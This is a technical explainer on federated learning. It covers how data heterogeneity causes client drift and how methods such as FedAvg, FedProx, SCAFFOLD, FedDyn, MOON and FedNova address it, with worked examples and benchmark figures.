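# Generalisation, robustness and fairness in federated learning: how methods are grouped and what data heterogeneity means for each group

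## Federated learning and the grouping of its methods

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders. Each holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only its update, which is the change that training made to the model. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type and photograph would help to train a keyboard or a photo app, but much of it is too private or too large to collect. Google later used the technique in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), which also lists proposals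 and projects in health records, drug discovery and reinsurance.

Engineers can shuffle all the records in a data centre and divide them evenly among the machines, but they cannot do this in a federation. One person's messages differ from another's, and a children's hospital sees different patients from a cancer centre. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), or refer to data heterogeneity. Most of the field's methods are built around how to treat a client that differs from the rest, and they do so in different ways.

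### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model and the training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data and arrives at a slightly different model.
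4. The server collects the updates and combines them, sometimes without waiting for the slowest clients.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

The aim of all this is to make a weighted sum of the clients' losses small. Let client $i$ hold $n_i$ examples, and let $F_i(w)$ be the average loss on those examples (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) for a model with parameters $w$. With $M$ clients, the federation looks for the $w$ that minimises

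$$F(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i F_i(w), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i = 1.$$

Two choices of the weights $a_i$ are common. With $a_i = n_i/n$, where $n$ is the total number of examples, every example counts equally, and $F$ is the loss on the pooled data. With $a_i = 1/M$, every client counts equally. If one hospital has 9,000 scans and another has 1,000, the first choice gives the large hospital nine times the weight of the small one, while the second gives each scan at the small hospital nine times the weight of a scan at the large one.

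The basic algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Its simplest case is worth writing out. Each client takes one gradient step on all its data, $w_i = w - \eta \nabla F_i(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The server then averages the resulting models with the weights of the objective:

$$\sum_i a_i w_i = w - \eta \sum_i a_i \nabla F_i(w) = w - \eta \nabla F(w).$$

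If all clients take part, this is exactly one gradient step on the shared objective, so heterogeneity in the clients' data does no harm. But taking one step per round requires many rounds, and for phones communication is the slow part. FedAvg therefore has each client take many steps before the server averages the models. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. From the second step on, however, each client computes its gradient at its own model instead of a common one, so the equation above no longer holds. The local models move toward their own optima, which researchers call client drift.

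Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not obviously produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks was a bad model when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg provides this common start because every round begins from the server's model. However, both sets of images were random samples from one source, so the experiment gives little evidence about clients whose data differ.

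### Many phones or a few hospitals

Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) distinguish two kinds of federation in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*. Cross-device federations consist mostly of mobile devices and can have millions of clients. Cross-silo federations consist of organisations, usually no more than a hundred.

Phones and hospitals also differ in how they take part in training. Avent and colleagues estimate, to an order of magnitude, that a cross-device run selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round, lasts 500 to 10,000 rounds and takes one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part once at most. The server cannot address it individually, and 5% or more of the selected devices drop out in a typical round. A hospital has a known identity, is nearly always available and can take part in every round.

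The number and type of clients determine which methods are usable. Some methods require each client to remember a correction from the previous round, or require the server to keep a record of each client's behaviour. This is practical with five hospitals but mostly impractical with five million phones. Payment matters most among organisations, since they may be competitors. A company may hesitate to contribute good data if a rival that contributes little receives the same model.

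### Four ways for data to differ

An example consists of an input $x$, such as a scan, and a label $y$, such as a diagnosis. Client $i$ draws its examples from a joint distribution $P_i(x,y)$, which factors in two ways:

$$P_i(x,y) = P_i(x \mid y)\,P_i(y) = P_i(y \mid x)\,P_i(x).$$

Avent and colleagues use these factors to sort the differences between clients. Four of them matter most here.

| Difference | What varies between clients | Hospital example |
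| --- | --- | --- |
| Label skew | $P_i(y)$, while $P(x \mid y)$ is the same | Half of a cancer centre's scans show a tumour, against one in twenty at a general hospital. |
| Domain skew | $P_i(x \mid y)$, while $P(y)$ is the same | Two hospitals see the same mix of diseases, but their scanners come from different makers and one gives brighter images. |
| Unequal data amounts | $n_i$ | A university hospital holds 100,000 scans and a rural clinic 800. |
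| Concept shift | $P_i(y \mid x)$, because the labelling rule differs | One hospital marks lung nodules as suspicious from 4 mm and another from 6 mm, so a 5 mm nodule has two correct labels. |

Concept shift is the hardest of these for a shared model, because no model given only the scan can label the 5 mm nodule correctly for both hospitals. Avent and colleagues conclude that such cases may require some form of personalisation, in which clients get their own models.

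Label skew can also make $P_i(y \mid x)$ vary between clients, though the effect is milder than in concept shift, where the correct label itself varies. Suppose that a certain shadow appears in 80% of scans with a tumour and in 20% of scans without one. At the cancer centre, where half the scans show a tumour, a scan with the shadow has a tumour with probability 0.8. At the general hospital, where 5% of scans show one, Bayes' rule gives $0.04/(0.04+0.19)$, or about 0.17. The best prediction from the same shadow therefore differs, even though tumours look alike at both places and the radiologists agree on every case.

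Papers use these names inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. For example, Avent and colleagues use "concept drift" for clients whose inputs look different under the same label, while Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*, use it for clients whose labels differ given the same input.

Real federations probably mix all four. In 2019, Avent and colleagues called characterising that mixture an important open question, and most experiments at the time simulated only label skew.

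### Imitating label skew with Dirichlet splits

Researchers usually imitate data heterogeneity by dividing a public dataset unevenly among clients. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) divided the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. They drew each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into parts, and then gave the client images in those proportions.

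The concentration parameter $\beta$ sets how unevenly classes are divided among clients. All clients get the same mix of classes when $\beta$ is very large, and each client ends up with a single class as $\beta$ approaches zero. The accuracy of FedAvg changed most at the low end of the range, where each client held close to one class.

Papers define $\beta$ differently, so their results at the same value are comparable only if their formulas agree. Hsu and colleagues draw from $\mathrm{Dir}(\beta p)$, where $p$ lists the overall class proportions and sums to one. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, draws from $\mathrm{Dir}(\beta \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, which gives each of the $K$ classes the full value $\beta$. With ten equally common classes and $\beta = 0.5$, two images picked at random from one client show the same class about 70% of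 the time under the first convention and about 25% under the second, compared with 10% if clients were identical. *Rethinking LoRA* describes its setting of 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, but the same value produces a far more lopsided split under the convention Hsu and colleagues use.

*Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) still simulates heterogeneous clients by splitting its data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, even though medical images differ between real hospitals. All its images come from one collection with one set of labels. The split therefore produces no domain skew, because a tumour looks the same at every simulated client, and no concept shift, because the same definition of a tumour applies at all of them.

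Results do not carry over easily even from one simulated split to another. *FedGPS* (2025), which draws on more than 1,100 groups of experiments, states that data heterogeneity makes existing methods less robust across different data distributions. A ranking of methods on one split is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another.

### Gradient dissimilarity

Mathematical work on federated learning needs a measure of heterogeneity that does not depend on the type of skew. The standard one is gradient dissimilarity, the average squared distance between each client's gradient and the mean gradient. With equal weights it is

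$$D(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left\lVert \nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F(w) \right\rVert^2 .$$

It is zero when all clients would change the model in the same way. Proofs commonly assume that it stays below some constant for every $w$.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, a paper on client drift, use a looser condition:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert \nabla F_i(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert^2, \qquad B \ge 1.$$

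The two are closely related, since expanding the square in $D(w)$ shows that the left-hand side here equals $\lVert \nabla F(w) \rVert^2 + D(w)$. For $B = 1$ the condition is therefore $D(w) \le G^2$. A larger $B$ allows the clients' gradients to differ more where the overall gradient is large. At the optimum of $F$, the clients' gradients may still be large, but they cancel out, so the overall gradient is zero and only $G^2$ remains in the bound.

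Gradient dissimilarity depends on both the data and the model, so two clients with very different data can have the same gradient at a particular $w$. The measure also does not show what caused the dissimilarity, since a new scanner, a different labelling rule and a forged update can all raise the observed spread by the same amount.

### Grouping methods by the problem they address

Researchers choose how to address that spread based on where they think it comes from. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023; journal version December 2024) groups the field's methods on that basis, under three headings with two problems each.

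Generalisation covers cross-client shift and out-of-client shift. Cross-client shift means differences among the clients that take part in training, which the survey divides into label skew and domain skew. This heterogeneity harms training because clients optimise in divergent directions, so the shared model learns slowly or badly. Out-of-client shift appears after deployment, when the model is applied to data from a source that took no part in training. Here, differences among the participants are also useful, because they are the federation's only evidence of how much data varies elsewhere. For example, if five participating hospitals use identical scanners, their data can't show how images would differ at a sixth hospital with another make.

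The survey places Byzantine attacks and backdoor attacks under robustness. A Byzantine client may send the server anything, and in the survey's usage it aims to ruin the model's general accuracy, either by mislabelling its own data or by tampering with the update directly. A backdoor attacker aims to keep the model's answers to ordinary inputs normal while making it give the attacker's label to inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Heterogeneity makes both kinds of attacker harder to detect. Many defences discount updates that lie far from the others, and Huang and colleagues point out that such defences assume honest clients have similar data.

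Fairness covers reward conflict and prediction bias. Reward conflict arises because clients contribute unequal amounts of data and computing but all receive the same model. Heterogeneity here means that clients differ in how useful they are to each other, and an unusual client may be very useful or barely useful at all. Prediction bias is uneven accuracy across clients, domains or groups. In this case, heterogeneity means that the shared model performs poorly for clients that differ from the rest.

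The scheme has no separate category for concept shift, where clients label the same input differently. It factors each client's data only as $P_i(x \mid y)P_i(y)$, treating domain skew as a change in the first factor and label skew as a change in the second. This factorisation can still represent concept shift, since a different labelling rule would also change these factors. But the survey's examples and test tasks all use one labelling rule, so a handwritten three is a three for every client. They therefore do not test how methods perform when clients disagree about the right label. This gap matters in medicine, where such disagreement is common. Avent and colleagues in 2019 and Pang and colleagues in 2026 both list differing labels as a separate type of heterogeneity.

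*ATR-Bench* (Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, instead groups methods under adaptation, trust and reasoning. Adaptation covers both kinds of shift, and its description also includes personalisation. Trust combines robustness and fairness, which the 2023 survey keeps separate. Combining them is awkward when considering unusual clients, because a defence may discard the same update that a fairness method would weight more heavily. Reasoning, meaning multi-step inference by language models across clients, is a new category, but Ashraf and colleagues ran no experiments on it because they lacked reliable metrics and models. Adaptation and trust contain much the same families of methods as the earlier groupings.

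### The 2023 benchmark

Huang and colleagues also tested methods from all three headings under shared settings. For label skew they used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all as images of 32 by 32 pixels. They split each dataset among 10 clients by Dirichlet draws, with $\beta$ from 1.0 down to 0.1, and trained for 100 rounds. For domain skew they gave each client a different domain. The PACS dataset, for instance, has 4 clients, one each for photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. To test out-of-client shift they held back one domain and trained on the other 3. In the attack experiments they made 20% or 40% of the clients malicious.

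Huang and colleagues used ten clients or fewer, which is a small cross-silo federation, so their results have little relevance to federations of phones. They also fixed a single random seed, which makes a run repeatable but hides how much the results would change with another seed. On CIFAR-10 at $\beta = 0.5$, FedAvg reached 66.96% accuracy and FedProx, a variant that penalises local models for differing from the shared one, reached 67.16%. With only one seed, we cannot tell whether this difference is due to chance.

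Some entries suggest that the noise is much larger. On Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg scored 83.82% at $\beta = 0.3$ and 90.15% at $\beta = 0.1$. Heavier skew should not raise accuracy by six points, so the difference is due to either chance or an error in the table. The settings also list one local learning rate per dataset, although Hsu and colleagues had found that this rate needs careful tuning when clients' data are heavily skewed and few clients report in each round.

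*ATR-Bench* repeats the 2023 benchmark's results exactly, including a stray third decimal in one CIFAR-10 entry (66.036), so the two benchmarks count as one set of measurements. These measurements are now dated. They compare the methods of their time on small tasks, and a gap of one or two points between methods means very little.

### Five hospitals

For example, five honest hospitals might train a one-parameter model and send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 in one round. With equal weights, the server applies their mean, 1.4, which is larger than four of the five updates. If the fifth hospital held half of all the scans and the others an eighth each, weighting by data size would give 2.0.

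If each update is a single gradient step with step size one, the gradient dissimilarity is 0.644, and the fifth hospital accounts for 80% of it. Among the other four hospitals alone, it would be 0.005. The server has to decide how to handle the fifth hospital.

- For cross-client shift, the methods keep the fifth hospital's data but correct its local training, so that the pull towards its own optimum does not displace the shared model.
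- For out-of-client shift, they treat the fifth hospital as a hint of what unseen hospitals may be like, and look for patterns that hold there as well as at the other four.
- Against malicious clients, they use robust aggregation to limit what any one update can do, for instance by taking the median, 1.0, in place of the mean.
- For reward conflict, they estimate how much better or worse the shared model is for the fifth hospital's presence and set its reward accordingly.
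- For prediction bias, they check whether the shared model fails the fifth hospital's patients and, if it does, give that hospital more weight, which moves the result from 1.4 towards 3.0.

Given the same five numbers, the third and fifth answers move the model in opposite directions. The hospitals in the example are honest, but the server cannot assume that, because an update of 3.0 from a children's hospital is identical to an update of 3.0 from an attacker.

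## Cross-client shift and the correction of client drift

Research on cross-client shift assumes that every client is honest and has data worth learning from, so it treats client drift as the problem. In a small enough example, we can compute exactly how far drift moves the shared model from the optimum of the joint objective.

### Drift with two clients

Two clients with equal weight fit a single number $w$. Their losses are

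$$F_1(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad F_2(w)=\tfrac{9}{2}(w-1)^2.$$

The first client's loss is lowest at $w=0$ and the second's at $w=1$, and the second loss has nine times the curvature of the first. Their joint loss is lowest at $w=0.9$, where the two gradients, $w$ and $9(w-1)$, sum to zero.

Suppose the server already holds the right answer, 0.9, and the step size is 0.1. After one local step the clients are at 0.81 and 0.99, and their average is still 0.9. At these new positions the gradients are 0.81 and −0.09, so they no longer cancel. A second step takes the clients to 0.729 and 0.999, with an average of 0.864. The second client barely moves because it has almost reached its own optimum, while the first is still far from its own.

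With $K$ local steps, the first client multiplies $w$ by $0.9^K$ and the second multiplies its distance from 1 by $0.1^K$. FedAvg settles where the average of the two results equals the starting point:

$$w = \frac{1-0.1^K}{2-0.9^K-0.1^K}.$$

| Local steps per round | FedAvg settles at | Joint loss there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.442 |
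| No limit | 0.50 | 0.625 |

More rounds do not help, because these are the fixed points of FedAvg. In the limit of many local steps, each client returns its own optimum, and the server averages 0 and 1 as if both clients' losses rose equally steeply away from their optima.

A smaller step size helps, but the model moves less in each round. With a step of 0.01 and ten local steps, it settles at 0.86 instead of 0.61. Karimireddy and colleagues formalise this trade-off as a lower bound. For any level $G$ of gradient dissimilarity, they construct strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with curvature at least $\mu$) on which FedAvg with two or more local steps has an error of order $G^2/(\mu R^2)$ after $R$ rounds, even if all clients take part and use all their data at every step. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many rounds, whereas ordinary gradient descent on the joint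 loss needs only a fixed number of extra rounds.

The displacement in this example comes from the difference in curvature between the clients' losses, since the distance between their optima does not cause it alone. If we replace the 9 in the second loss with a 1, the clients' optima still differ, but FedAvg settles at the joint optimum of 0.5 for any number of local steps. Karimireddy and colleagues reach a related conclusion for quadratic losses, where similar curvature makes local steps useful however far apart the optima lie.

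### Accuracy lost under label skew

Neural networks are not quadratic, so the example doesn't show how much drift lowers accuracy in practice. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, measured the drop in accuracy on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and recordings of ten spoken keywords. They split each dataset evenly among ten clients in three ways: shuffled, with two classes per client, and with one class per client. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the pooled data. Test accuracies with the smaller batch size were as follows.

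| Dataset | Pooled data | FedAvg, shuffled | FedAvg, two classes each | FedAvg, one class each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.0% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 82.6% | 68.5% | 32.8% |
| Keywords | 86.3% | 86.6% | 71.2% | 31.8% |

Splitting the data across clients reduced accuracy almost not at all when the classes stayed mixed, but sorting the data by class reduced it by up to 55 percentage points. When Zhao and colleagues started from a network already trained on CIFAR-10, further training with FedAvg on one-class clients lowered its accuracy to 61.7%.

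Most of the accuracy loss came at the most extreme skew, however. Zhao and colleagues measured skew by summing the gaps between a client's class proportions and the overall ones. With ten equally common classes, this sum is 0 for a shuffled split and 1.8 for one class per client. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81% at 0, 80% at 0.72, 74% at 1.44 and 44% at 1.8. FedAvg therefore lost only seven points at 1.44, a level at which a client could have 82% of its images in one class and 2% in each of the others.

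With one class per client and the larger batch size, five passes over the local data gave 44.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a single pass gave 43.9%, although more local work should increase drift and lower accuracy. A single pass already took 50 steps, so the clients had probably drifted about as far as they could.

Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that MNIST images vary little within a class and differ clearly between classes, so good results on MNIST can overstate how well a method will do on harder data.

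### Holding clients near the shared model

The simplest remedy is to keep local models from moving far. FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, adds a penalty to each client's loss. In round $t$, client $i$ approximately minimises

$$F_i(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2,$$

where $w_t$ is the model the server sent out and $\mu$ (here a setting, not the curvature above) controls how strongly the penalty pulls back towards it.

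In the two-client example, when clients minimise this penalised loss exactly, the shared model converges to $9(1+\mu)/(18+10\mu)$. This limit is 0.64 for $\mu=1$, 0.84 for $\mu=10$ and 0.89 for $\mu=100$, and it approaches 0.9 as $\mu$ grows but never reaches it. A larger $\mu$ also slows convergence. The remaining distance to the limit shrinks by 70% per round for $\mu=1$, by 28% for $\mu=10$ and by only about 5% for $\mu=100$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) find the same trade-off in their general analysis in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*.

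FedProx also includes the partial work of slow devices in its average. In the version of FedAvg that Li and colleagues compare it with, the server drops any device that has not completed its local passes in time, which loses data and may bias the sample if slow devices hold unusual data. Li and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets with between 143 and 1,000 devices, including Shakespeare's plays with one speaking role per device and tweets with one account per device. They selected ten devices per round and made 0%, 50% or 90% of them too slow to finish.

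"Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks" reports that FedProx raised test accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points in highly heterogeneous settings, where 90% of devices are slow and FedAvg discards most of the work. The gain therefore combines the benefit of keeping that work with the benefit of the penalty. Accepting partial work made training faster and more stable even with no penalty ($\mu=0$), and a positive $\mu$ improved it further. FedProx adds no communication and clients need no memory between rounds, but it requires choosing $\mu$, and a positive value can slow training when the clients' data are alike.

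### Correcting the direction of local steps

SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, leaves clients free to move and changes the direction in which they do so. Each client keeps a control variate $c_i$, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, $c$. A local step on client $i$'s model $y_i$ is then

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i-\eta\,\bigl(g_i(y_i)-c_i+c\bigr),$$

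where $g_i$ is the client's gradient on a batch of its data. The correction takes out the part of the gradient that is peculiar to the client and puts in the average for the federation. After the last local step, the client refreshes $c_i$ in one of two ways. It can compute its gradient at the server's model, which costs another pass over its data, or it can reuse the average of the gradients it has just computed, which is nearly free. It sends the server both its change in model and its change in $c_i$.

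At $w=0.9$ in the two-client example, the control variates are 0.9 and −0.9, which average to zero. Each client's corrected gradient is therefore zero, so the model stays at 0.9 however many local steps the clients take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction as one that cancels each client's gradient at the shared optimum, so that all clients converge to the same point.

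The step size must still be chosen carefully. If both clients compute their control variates at the server's model and take steps of size 0.1, two local steps per round reduce the distance to 0.9 by 75%, compared with 50% for a single ordinary step. With ten local steps, the model overshoots and oscillates, which reduces the distance by only 9% per round, and with twenty it diverges. The convergence proofs therefore require a smaller local step size as the number of local steps grows.

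Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, divided among 100 clients. They either sorted all the data by label or shuffled 10% and sorted the rest. The table gives the number of rounds that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, needed to reach 50% test accuracy with 20% of clients taking part in each round. SGD here means one gradient step per round on each client's full data.

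| Method | Passes over local data per round | Rounds, fully sorted | Rounds, 10% shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 1 | 317 | 365 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 428 | 34 |
| FedAvg | 20 | over 1,000 | 18 |
| FedProx | 5 | over 1,000 | 794 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 152 | 20 |
| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 |

On fully sorted data, more local work slows FedAvg until it falls behind SGD, as the drift account predicts. SCAFFOLD beats both throughout. FedProx does badly, but Karimireddy and colleagues fixed its penalty at $\mu=1$ and acknowledge that careful tuning can improve it.

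The results in the last column weaken the case for correction. With only a tenth of the data shuffled, more local work makes FedAvg faster. SCAFFOLD still needs fewer rounds, but it sends twice as much data in each because it sends a control variate with every model. Its 11 rounds use as much traffic as 22 rounds of FedAvg, which needed only 18. Measured by total data sent, FedAvg does better than SCAFFOLD at every amount of local work on the partly shuffled data, but worse at every amount on the sorted data.

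SCAFFOLD's guarantee holds however much clients differ, but the number of rounds it needs includes a term $N/S$, the number of clients divided by the number selected per round. A client's control variate is useful only if that client is selected again. The term is 5 with 100 clients and 20 selected per round, but 10,000 with five million phones and 500 selected per round, which is as many rounds as a large cross-device run lasts.

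FedDyn gets a similar correction without the extra traffic. In *Federated Learning Based on Dynamic Regularization* (2021), Acar, Zhao and colleagues have each client minimise

$$F_i(w)-\langle g_i,w\rangle+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the client's gradient at the end of its previous local training and $\alpha$ is a setting. The last term is FedProx's penalty. The middle term cancels the client's private pull, so the two-client example comes to rest at 0.9. The client updates $g_i$ from how far its model moved and keeps it on the device, while the server maintains a correction of its own. Only models travel between them.

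The theory assumes that clients solve this local problem exactly, which takes more computation on each device. For convex losses, the number of rounds grows with the square root of the ratio of all devices to active ones, whereas Acar and colleagues give SCAFFOLD's rate as growing with the ratio itself. With a tenth of devices active, the factor is about 3 for FedDyn and 10 for SCAFFOLD. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, FedDyn reached 80.7% accuracy in 232 rounds, SCAFFOLD in 297 (with doubled traffic), FedAvg in 863 and FedProx in 930. Clients must still store $g_i$ between rounds, so phones that take part only once remain a problem for FedDyn.

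### Which layers drift

Results for SCAFFOLD on deep networks conflict. Acar and colleagues found that it reached 42.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, in 165 rounds, while FedAvg took 959. Li, He and Song (2021), in *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, also used CIFAR-100 but trained ResNet-50, a much larger network than those in SCAFFOLD's own tests. SCAFFOLD ended at 52.5% accuracy and FedAvg at 64.5%. They used one learning rate for all methods, which may have suited some better than others, but the twelve-point gap is large.

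A possible reason is that a deep network does not drift evenly. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, trained VGG-11, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with FedAvg and examined each layer separately. For client updates $m_i$ in a given layer, they computed the drift diversity

$$\xi=\frac{\sum_i\lVert m_i\rVert^2}{\lVert\sum_i m_i\rVert^2}.$$

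With ten clients, $\xi$ is 0.1 if all updates are identical, 1 if they are equally large and at right angles, and above 1 if they cancel. Li and colleagues also measured how similarly the clients' models represented the same test images. The early layers behaved similarly whether the split was nearly even or heavily skewed. Under heavy skew, the final classification layers differed most between clients, in both the direction and size of their updates.

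FedPVR applies SCAFFOLD's correction to the final layers only. It is based on the conclusion that FedAvg learns usable visual features even from skewed data and goes wrong mainly in the last step, from features to class labels. With this change, the control variates add at most a tenth of the model's size to the traffic, whereas SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic. FedPVR matched or beat the full correction in the paper's tests. That conclusion about features comes from one architecture and from label skew. Domain skew, where the images themselves look different, could well affect the early layers more.

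Label skew affects the classifier because a client with no pictures of cats can reduce its loss by never predicting "cat", and it quickly learns to do so during local training. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) demonstrates this with five clients that received the same model after 400 rounds on CIFAR-10 and trained it locally once more. Accuracy rose on each client's common classes, fell sharply on its rare ones and dropped almost to zero on those it lacked.

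The method in that paper, FedLC, changes the local loss. A network gives each class $y$ a score $f_y(x)$, called a logit, and normally predicts the class with the highest. During local training FedLC subtracts a handicap that depends on the number $n_y$ of local examples:

$$L(y;f(x))=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)-\tau n_y^{-1/4}}}{\sum_{j\neq y}e^{f_j(x)-\tau n_j^{-1/4}}},$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength. For $\tau=1$, a class with 10,000 examples has a handicap of 0.1 and a class with 16 examples has one of 0.5, so the model must learn a wider margin for the rare class. The handicap grows without bound as $n_j$ approaches zero. A missing class therefore nearly vanishes from the sum, and local training no longer has much reason to push its score down.

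FedLC needs only the client's own class counts, which stay on the device, and it sends nothing extra. It assumes that clients differ only in label proportions, so it does not correct for a new scanner or a different labelling rule. Huang and colleagues add that methods like this, which change the local loss without outside information, tend to be sensitive to their settings and fragile under severe heterogeneity.

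MOON, the method that Li and colleagues propose in the 2021 paper, works on the features instead. For each input, the client computes three representations (the vectors just before the output layer): $z$ from the model in training, $z_{\text{glob}}$ from the shared model and $z_{\text{prev}}$ from its own model of the previous round. It then adds a contrastive term to its loss,

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z,z_{\text{glob}})/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z_{\text{glob}})/\tau}+e^{s(z,z_{\text{prev}})/\tau}},$$

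where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ here is a temperature. Training reduces this term by moving the representation towards the shared model's and away from the client's old one. The assumption is that the shared model has the better features, which is plausible when each client sees a skewed subset of the classes.

With ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, MOON reached 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.3% and 64.5% for FedAvg. These are averages over three runs, which varied by about half a point. MOON's gain is larger than the variation between runs but small compared with the gain from federation itself, since clients that trained alone averaged 46.3% and 22.3%.

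MOON does not seem to work reliably with other optimisers. *Adaptive Federated Learning with Auto-Tuned Clients* (2023) reports that adding its loss failed to help most of the optimisers tested on CIFAR-10 and often lowered their final accuracy. MOON also requires each client to hold three full models in memory, and the same experiments on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 ran out of memory.

### Changing the data

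If skewed data cause the drift, making the data less skewed should also reduce it. Zhao and colleagues gave every client a small shared set of examples from all classes. They divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 images among ten clients, each holding a single class, and drew the shared set from another 10,000 images. Without sharing, FedAvg reached about 44% accuracy. A shared set one tenth the size of the clients' data raised this to 74%, and larger sets raised it to almost 79%. When clients started from a model trained on the one-tenth set, giving them only half of that set, or 5% of the clients' data, produced almost the same gain.

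The result is less impressive because the starting model, which Zhao and colleagues trained on the shared images alone, already reached about 60% accuracy. Training on a few thousand well-mixed images in one place gave higher accuracy than plain FedAvg did on 40,000 images held by one-class clients. This is strong evidence that skew is harmful, but it also means much of the improvement came from data that were never private.

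Zhao and colleagues argue that sharing poses no privacy problem, since the shared set is separate from the clients' data. How hard such a set is to obtain depends on the kind of data. A company can easily collect public photographs, but a balanced public set of scans of a rare disease may not exist. If clients contribute their own records, they give up the protection that federated learning was meant to provide.

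Other methods create data to supply the missing variety. Huang and colleagues describe some that blend examples, using averages of other clients' data to imitate mixing across the whole federation, and others that train a generative model to produce artificial examples. Both can leak private information, because an average of a few records or a generated image may resemble a real patient's data. Both are also limited by the data the clients hold, so a generator cannot learn the appearance of a tumour from hospitals that have no examples of it.

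A server can also reduce the measured heterogeneity by selecting which data or clients to use, which means giving up the assumption that every client's data are worth learning from. Choosing clients whose data resemble the overall mix speeds up training considerably and requires no new data. But Huang and colleagues warn that it favours mainstream clients and may leave out the others. In the earlier example of five hospitals, this rule would drop the fifth, and its patients would then have no influence on a model that may later diagnose them.

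### Corrections on the server

Some of the distortion comes from the way the server combines updates. If every client makes one pass over its data in batches of 100, a hospital with 9,000 scans takes 90 steps and one with 1,000 scans takes 10. Dataset size then affects the FedAvg update twice, through the number of steps and through the averaging weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The effective weights are proportional to $0.9\times90$ and $0.1\times10$, so the large hospital has 98.8% of the influence instead of 90%.

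Wang and colleagues proved that under such conditions FedAvg minimises a different objective from the intended one, and that the two optima can lie arbitrarily far apart. Their remedy, FedNova, divides each client's update $\Delta_i$ by its number of local steps $\tau_i$ before averaging:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\tau_{\text{eff}}\sum_i a_i\frac{\Delta_i}{\tau_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the intended weight and $\tau_{\text{eff}}$ sets the overall length of the step. The correction adds almost no overhead, and fast clients can do more work without gaining influence. In simulations with 30 clients and unequal numbers of steps, FedNova came much closer to the true optimum than FedAvg or FedProx. A method with control variates similar to SCAFFOLD's diverged when the number of steps varied at random.

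FedNova corrects only the error caused by clients taking different numbers of local steps. When all clients take the same number of steps, it is identical to FedAvg, so the two-client example would still settle at 0.61 if each client took ten steps.

*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) introduced FedOpt, which treats the clients' average change, with its sign reversed, as if it were a gradient. The server can then pass this pseudo-gradient to any standard optimiser. FedAdam, for example, uses Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. As *Client-Centric Federated Adaptive Optimization* (2025) writes it, the server's update is

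$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon},$$

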